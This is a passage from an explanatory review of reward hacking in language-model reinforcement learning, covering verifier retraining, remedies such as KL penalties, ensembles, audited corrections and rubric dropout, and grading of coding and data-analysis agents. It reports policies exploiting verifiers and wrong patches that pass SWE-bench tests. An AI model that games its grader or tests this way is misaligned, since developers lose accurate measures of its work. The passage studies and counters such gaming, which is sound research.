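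The more serious harm comes when a developer responds to the falling rating by retraining the component. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on a task in which two language models, Llama and Phi, designed signal-processing pipelines for heart recordings. The component checked without error whether a pipeline fitted its time and memory limits. The researchers then retrained it on the trained policy's output in three ways. The table shows how well the component could still rank pipelines generated before the policy's training by whether they met the limits.

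| Retraining data | Llama, neural network | Llama, decision trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Labels for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| Labels for the limits | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Labels for the limits, plus old output | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training the component on labels for overall success makes it predict overall success instead of its own condition. When the researchers used components retrained this way to choose among 16 pipelines, the share of chosen pipelines that broke the limits rose by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points. Labels for the limits are correct, but a policy that has learned to respect the limits produces few examples of breaking them.

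Keeping the component's own failures in the data limits the damage. In the retraining experiment, adding as many pipelines from the original policy as from the trained one prevented nearly all of it. The rating should likewise use only the component's own failures. Finding these in fresh output takes more labelling as q rises. Collecting 100 requires about 120 labelled failures when q is 0.16 and 2,500 when q is 0.96. Using an archive from early in training avoids most of that labelling. The retraining experiment used small classifiers and a condition that a program can check exactly, so the size of the effect for a language-model verifier is unknown.

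### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Largest policy in the comparisons below | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting KL divergence | 8 billion parameters | Running the original policy on every rollout |
| Ensembles | Small by current standards | Running several verifiers |
| Updating the verifier (R2M) | 8 billion | Training a small added module |
| Projected audit correction | 0.5 billion | Trusted labels throughout training |
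| Rubric dropout | 8 billion | Almost none |
| Mixing in exact checks | 7 billion | Problems with checkable answers |

Developers have used some of these in much larger runs, but without the controlled comparisons that would show how much each one helped.

### Limiting KL divergence

Developers often estimate the KL penalty one token at a time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty for each token as the penalty weight β times the logarithm of the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under the original policy. A token that has become ten times as probable receives a penalty of 2.3β. Text that exploits the verifier is often text that the original policy would rarely have written, so the penalty reduces the net reward for producing it.

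The evidence that the penalty limits reward hacking is mixed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports more reward hacking with smaller penalties. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter policy trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge with four penalty weights and with no penalty. According to a stronger judge, the hacking was similar in all five runs. Gao and colleagues had found years earlier that the penalty improved the gold reward no more than early stopping did. These results are compatible if the penalty mainly limits how far the policy moves, without improving the direction in which it moves.

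*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it does not fix the faulty reward. It also cites recent large-scale reasoning runs that succeeded without such a penalty.

The penalty can also preserve errors that training would have removed. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments, training suppressed wrong answers that the verifier accepted on only one problem each. A strong penalty kept the policy at its original mix of right and wrong accepted answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

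Gradient regularization is a proposed alternative that steers training towards regions where small changes to the policy barely change the reward, on the theory that learned rewards are more accurate there. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the method beat a KL penalty in a range of experiments, including math tasks graded by a language model. However, accepted errors still grew with gradient regularization in Moya and colleagues' toy problems.

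### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each solution with several verifiers and lowers the score when they disagree. If three verifiers give an exploit 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.47 and the lowest score is 0.2, so an exploit that fools only one verifier receives little reward. In 2024 Coste and colleagues found that this reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because errors shared by all the members remain. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which reviews this work, says that ensembles help most when their members differ before reward-model training.

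A standard formula shows how much shared errors cost. If the errors of n verifiers have correlation ρ with one another, their average is as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent verifiers. With a correlation of 0.44, nine verifiers are worth two. Real panels may be about this bad, judging by the title of a 2026 paper by Kohli that *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites: "Nine judges, two effective votes". The developer still pays for nine. The same arithmetic applies to a monitoring panel, which is a reason to choose its members from different companies and to keep some human labels.

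### Updating the verifier as the policy changes

A fixed verifier was trained on text that the policy no longer writes. Retraining the whole verifier at every step would take too much compute, so *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that freezes the reward model's language model and trains only its scoring layer and an added module. The module takes as input the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes while it processes an answer. After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer in each group to the lowest-scoring one. Another term in the loss spreads out scores that have become nearly equal.

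R2M raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's length-corrected win rate on a chat benchmark from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the scoring layer, without the hidden states, raised it to 31.0%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. R2M required little extra computation.

The weak point is that R2M uses its own scores to choose the better answer in each training pair. If the top-scoring answer is an exploit, the update trains the verifier to score it even higher. The gain in accuracy suggests that this wasn't the main effect here, but the tests covered chat and summarization, where good and bad answers may be easier to tell apart than sound and unsound proofs. DeepSeek retrained its proof verifier at a far larger scale and avoided some of the problem by using a meta-verification step to confirm the faults behind each new label.

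### Correcting updates with audited labels

Moya and colleagues use trusted labels to change the update itself. An auditor labels some of the accepted answers, and the algorithm works out which change to the policy would make the audited errors less probable. Subtracting that change directly could make correct answers less probable too, since both kinds depend on the same parameters. The method, projected audit correction, therefore removes the part of the correction that would affect the acceptance rate:

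$$\text{update} = g - \lambda\Big(h - \frac{g^\top h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\Big)$$

Here g is the direction that raises the verifier's reward fastest, h is the direction that raises the probability of the audited errors fastest, and λ sets the strength of the correction. For a small step, the correction leaves the total probability of accepted answers unchanged, so any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

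In the test, a model with half a billion parameters had to replace a string of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. After training with ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

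This remedy produced the largest improvement of any discussed here, but on the easiest task. The task had one exploit, which looked the same every time, so a label on one instance carried over to the others. The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Labeling would be the main burden at scale. If the verifier accepted half the answers in a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, with 5.3 million rollouts, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers would take about 660,000 labels.

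### Rubric dropout

Rubric dropout removes a random part of the rubric at each training step. Yang and colleagues drop 30% or 50% of the criteria and always keep at least three. They grade every answer in a group on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares the answers' scores with one another.

Suppose one answer leads its group by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average two points. The first lead is either four or zero, while the second usually stays between one and three. Exploiting a single criterion therefore earns a much noisier reward than improving broadly. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

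The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies.

| | Medical, best score | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Even with half the criteria hidden, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 for the full rubric. A developer who monitors the run and stops near the peak would gain only 0.3 points in medicine and 2.3 in science from using dropout. It is most useful to developers who can't monitor often.

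Rubrics often state one requirement several times. If three criteria state it, dropping each with a 50% chance removes all three only one time in eight. Block dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, and it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons. But nearly every setting had only one run. The one setting with two runs was a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, where ordinary dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1. The full rubric scored 23.2, so dropout beat it in only one of the two runs. Block dropout's 2.8-point lead also comes from this setting, and in the other pair of runs it was 1.1 points behind.

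### Mixing in exact checks

The last remedy replaces some of the learned reward with checks that the policy can't exploit. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, checking answers on a tenth of the problems made training on step scores much more stable, though one run still collapsed. DeepSeek-R1's developers were similarly cautious at full scale, using learned preference rewards only near the end of training.

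The number of exact checks a run needs depends on how much more reward the exploit gets than honest solutions do. Suppose an exploit always scores 1.0 with the learned verifier and is always wrong, while honest solutions average 0.85 and are right half the time. If exact checks replace the learned score on a tenth of the problems, the exploit still averages 0.90, compared with 0.815 for honest solutions. Honest solutions score higher only when the checks cover more than about 23% of the problems. If they averaged 0.97 with the learned verifier instead, 6% would be enough. GRPO's normalization within groups changes the exact thresholds, but checking a small share of problems can still fail to stop an exploit with a large reward advantage.

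Problems with checkable answers are the easiest source of trusted labels, but a problem is no longer an independent test once the developer has used it for the reward. Developers should therefore keep some of these problems out of training. A reward based on answer keys also rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

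## Grading agents that act over many steps

An AI agent that fixes a bug searches the code, opens files, edits them and runs tests, often for dozens or hundreds of steps. Each step consists of an action and its result, so a grader that reads only the agent's text can miss what happened. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that reported drawing a 5.5 km risk zone on a deforestation map. The code ran without an error, but the zone was missing from the image, and a process reward model passed the step. General-purpose graders also often fail useful steps, such as guessing a column name, getting an error and then looking up the right name.

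Monte Carlo labels also take a lot of compute when rollouts are long. In *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software agent's 9,600 training rollouts averaged about 47 steps and five and a half minutes each. Labeling one such rollout by running eight continuations from every step, each about half a rollout long, would take around 17 hours of agent time. Binary search for the first error would cut this to about two hours, but it assumes that agents don't recover from their errors, and they often do. Every continuation would also need its own copy of the workspace as it was at the step where the continuation starts.

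Most developers therefore wait for a test at the end. That test gives all 47 steps the same reward, and it may be wrong.

### Errors in the final test

The standard benchmark for software agents is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch succeeds if the hidden tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the other tests still pass.

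In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write wrong patches that might still pass the tests. Of 49 sampled tasks, 28.5% accepted at least one wrong patch. The first round of attempts succeeded on nine tasks, and two more rounds that drew on earlier failures succeeded on another five. R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks built for training agents, had similar gaps, with 4 of 16 tasks accepting a wrong patch on the first try. *Probe to Generate* (2026) altered programs in all 500 tasks. Simple mechanical changes got past the tests in 10% of tasks, and changes written by a language model did so in 76%.

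These rates depend on how hard someone looks for a gap, and they don't show how often ordinary agents submit wrong patches that pass. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) come closer in *SWE-ABS*. They wrote stronger tests and ran them on patches from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Rajan also found that 134 model submissions scored about 14 percentage points higher on the tasks flagged as accepting wrong patches than on other tasks of similar difficulty. This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of submissions, because they all faced the same 14 flagged tasks. Those tasks come from two software projects and may be easier for some other reason.

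Tests can also reject correct patches. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, chosen from tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. Some tests required details that were missing from the task description, while others checked too little to catch an incomplete fix.

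Even sound tests don't check everything a software project needs. The research organisation METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them. The maintainers would not have merged many of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. They could reject a patch for poor code quality, which the tests don't measure.

Having a language model write more tests can introduce new errors. Rajan tried this on 11 weak tasks, and another model judged that the new tests would catch the wrong patches in 10 of them. But when Rajan ran 105 of the generated tests on the correct solutions, 65 failed. One test expected a function to do the opposite of what it does. Discarding the faulty tests left only three repaired tasks, and asking the model to try again brought the number to nine.

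A new test that accepts the reference solution may still reject a different correct one. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that SWE-ABS's developers found new tests tied to details of the reference patch in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) uses a stricter filter. It turns examples that expose a wrong patch into tests, then keeps a test only if the reference patch and every patch not labelled wrong pass it. However, the labels still come from language models. Two of the researchers each checked 15 patches labelled wrong, and one agreed with 10 of the labels and the other with 12.

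Errors in the tests can also harm training. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a study in which making half of the training verifiers too permissive cut true capability by 7 points. A deliberately loosened verifier may be easier to exploit than a test suite with a few accidental gaps, so accidental errors could reduce capability by less.

### What the grader looks at

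Several recent designs give the policy more information than a final pass or fail. SWE-MILE runs the hidden tests while the agent is still working. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's work with a rubric written for the issue. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) predicts the final result from the opening steps. DataPRM, Qiu and colleagues' grader for data analysis, runs code of its own. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed rules to intermediate products such as quotations and calculations. SWE-RM, an earlier model by Shum and colleagues, reads a finished rollout and predicts whether it solved the issue, without running tests.

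The designs used different policies and tasks, so the scores below are comparable only within a row.

| Grader | What it examines | Cost | Score | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-MILE | Test results and files opened during the rollout | A second workspace; about 2 seconds added per rollout | 63.8% | 58.2%, training on final tests |
| SWE-TRACE in training | The finished rollout, against a rubric | A model judgment per rollout | 63.5% | 61.1%, training on final tests |
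| SWE-TRACE in use | Each proposed action | 36.5 minutes per issue, up from 22.4 | 71.2% | 63.5%, one ordinary attempt |
| Early prediction | The first 40 steps | 52.7% fewer tokens during training, but full rollouts needed beforehand | 51.6% | 49.7%, training on final tests |
| DataPRM | Each step, its result and the data files | About 21,000 tokens per sample | 40.9%, best of 16 | 38.0%, majority voting |
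| Fixed rules | Quotations, calculations and records of code runs | No model judge | 60.2% | 57.7%, training on final answers |
| SWE-RM | The finished rollout, without tests | Completing and reading eight rollouts | 61.6%, best of 8 | 58.6%, random choice |

The DataPRM scores are from DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, and the fixed-rule scores are from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The other scores are from SWE-bench Verified, so errors in its tests affect them.

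### Running tests during the rollout

SWE-MILE keeps a second copy of the agent's workspace. Whenever the agent changes the code, the system repeats the change in the copy and runs the tests there while the agent carries on. It rates the state of the work by

$$\Phi = 0.05\,f + 0.2\,\big(p - 0.1\cdot\mathbb{1}[b>0] - 0.5\,b\big)$$

Here f measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found and read, p is the share of originally failing tests that now pass, and b is the share of originally passing tests that now fail. A step's reward is the change in Φ, as in the potential-based shaping described earlier.

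Suppose a bug causes four tests to fail while 200 others pass. An edit that fixes two of the four but breaks ten of the others makes the part in brackets 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.375, so the step earns 0.075. Repairing the damage later earns another 0.025. An agent can't gain by breaking tests and then repairing them, because breaking them first loses the reward that repairing them earns. Opening the same file twice also earns nothing extra.

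SWE-MILE also gives each step a fifth of the later rewards, discounted by distance, so a useful search gets some credit for the edit that follows. Because it adds this process credit to the advantage from the final test, it does not guarantee, as strict shaping does, that the best policy stays the same.

Without the progress rewards, the score fell from 63.8% to 59.4%, so they account for most of the lead over ordinary GRPO. Removing only the test results lowered the score by 3.1 points, and removing only the file measure lowered it by 1.8. The trained agent also needed fewer steps, averaging 82 compared with 114 under GRPO.

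The method depends heavily on good tests. If a hidden test accepts only one implementation, SWE-MILE rewards each edit that moves towards it. The list of relevant files can come from the reference patch, so the method may penalise a sound fix made in other files. Wrong patches that pass the tests also earn the full test reward, so more frequent checks make the signal more detailed but not more accurate.

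### Judging the work against a rubric

The abstract of *SWE-TRACE* promises feedback on intermediate steps, but in reinforcement learning its grader gives each completed rollout a single score, s, between 0 and 1. The rubric covers matters such as which files the agent should examine, what kind of edit the issue needs and whether the agent wastes steps. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if they fail} \end{cases}$$

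with γ between one half and one. If γ is 0.7, a passing rollout gets at least 0.7 and a failing one at most 0.3, so tidy work can't outscore a patch that passes. But the rubric still decides between failed rollouts. When a whole group fails, it supplies all of the advantages, the situation in which an ungated reasoning score probably misled the programming policies discussed earlier. Han and colleagues don't report such a failure, and the policy trained with the rubric used about 10% fewer tokens than the one trained on tests alone.

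SWE-TRACE scores individual actions only after training, when the agent is in use. The policy proposes several next actions, the grader rates them, and the agent carries out the best one. On the 30-billion-parameter model, this took 36.5 minutes per issue and solved 71.2% of issues, while completing several rollouts in parallel and choosing among them took 63.8 minutes and solved 69.9%. The difference in accuracy is only about six issues out of 500, so the time saved is the stronger result.

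### Stopping before the result is known

Yao and colleagues stop each training rollout after 40 steps. Before training, a stronger model compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and writes a rubric that distinguishes them. During training, a judge scores the opening steps against this rubric, and no tests are run.

More groups provide a training signal when the judge grades them. With final tests, 34.3% of groups had to be discarded because every rollout got the same reward, compared with 9.9% when the judge could discard groups it couldn't separate. The 1.9-point accuracy gain is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap slightly and leave out variation between training runs. The 52.7% saving excludes the rollouts needed to write the rubrics.

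When two rollouts had different test results, the judge preferred the successful one only 60.9% of the time. Part of this disagreement is unavoidable, so the figure doesn't by itself show that the judge is too inaccurate to train on. Suppose one opening leads to success 70% of the time and another 50%. If exactly one of them succeeds, it will be the better opening 70% of the time. Even a judge that always preferred the better opening would therefore disagree with the tests in 30% of these cases.

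The same approach can guide a search for solutions. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, choosing among eight candidates in 60-step stages solved 67.6% of issues, six percentage points more than using SWE-RM to grade complete rollouts. A perfect choice from the ordinary set of eight would have solved 76.2%, so both graders missed many available solutions. SWE-RM's training rollouts came mainly from a different model, Qwen 3 Coder, which may partly explain its lower result.

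Graders that don't run tests are still useful, because generated tests often don't distinguish correct patches from wrong ones. In *R2E-Gym* (2025), most generated tests either didn't reproduce the bug or failed on the correct patch. For a small share of problems, up to 10% of the tests accepted wrong patches and rejected correct ones.

Training can improve a verifier that grades code patches. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of incorrect patches that a verifier rejected from 73.0% to 87.4%, and the trained verifier also accepted more of the correct ones. Replacing the original verifier with the trained one, while keeping the same model to write the patches, raised the share of issues solved from 31.9% to 36.5%.

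### Checking data and intermediate products

DataPRM can open the data files, run code and query images before it scores a step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0 for an error the agent can't recover from, and 0.5 for a mistake whose error message could help the agent correct itself. The wrong column name would get 0.5, while the missing risk zone should get 0 if the grader checks the image.

General graders did poorly on the same data-analysis tasks. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the best process reward models on ProcessBench, picked a right answer 31.3% of the time from 8 solutions and 29.1% from 16. DataPRM, which has only 4 billion parameters, improved from 39.8% to 40.9%. A version of DataPRM that reasoned about steps without running code or using the middle score reached 38.9%, two points lower. That is a difference of about nine questions on this benchmark, which supports the design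 but doesn't show a large effect.

Qiu and colleagues also used DataPRM in reinforcement learning, giving equal weight to the final answer and the average step score. The policy reached 78.7% on one data-analysis benchmark and 64.8% on another, ahead of a policy trained on final answers alone. A known weakness of averaging step scores, however, is that an agent can raise the average by adding easy steps.

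Xu and colleagues use fixed rules instead of model judgments. The rules check whether a quotation appears in its source, whether a written calculation is correct, or whether saved tests give the recorded result when run again. A failed check identifies the specific output and the step that produced it. These checks raised accuracy on HotpotQA by about 2.5 points with each of two training algorithms, GRPO and PPO.

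Process checks work much worse as the only reward. Training on them alone reached 47.3% on HotpotQA, barely above the untrained model's 46.8%, even though the checks used evidence people had marked as relevant. An agent can quote a real passage and still answer the wrong question. On visual mathematics, a model judge did slightly better than rule-based checks, which couldn't check whether the agent had understood the image. Xu and colleagues note that their tasks were short, so the title's claim about long-horizon reasoning needs more evidence.

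### Agents that use applications

Agents that operate business software or everyday applications can complete a request and still do damage elsewhere. WorkArena tests agents on workplace tasks in a web browser. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* cites a bug report, based on reading the code, that WorkArena's checker for deleting a record would also accept an agent that deleted unrelated records. A grader for such tasks has to compare the application's whole state before and after, including everything that should have stayed the same.

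Replacing the checker with a language model brings different errors. *Veritas* (2026) examined the judge for MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of agents that use external tools. When the judge scored the same answers twice with its sampling randomness turned off, it changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks. On 100 tasks, it rejected answers with numbers that were off by 4%, although its instructions allowed 5%. The inconsistency adds noise to any reward based on the judge, while the strictness about numbers would push a policy trained on that reward in a consistent direction.

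Hand-written checks had gaps too. For DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, *Veritas* removed one block of changes at a time from each task's correct patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still got full marks, although some of the missing blocks may have had little effect on the program's behavior.
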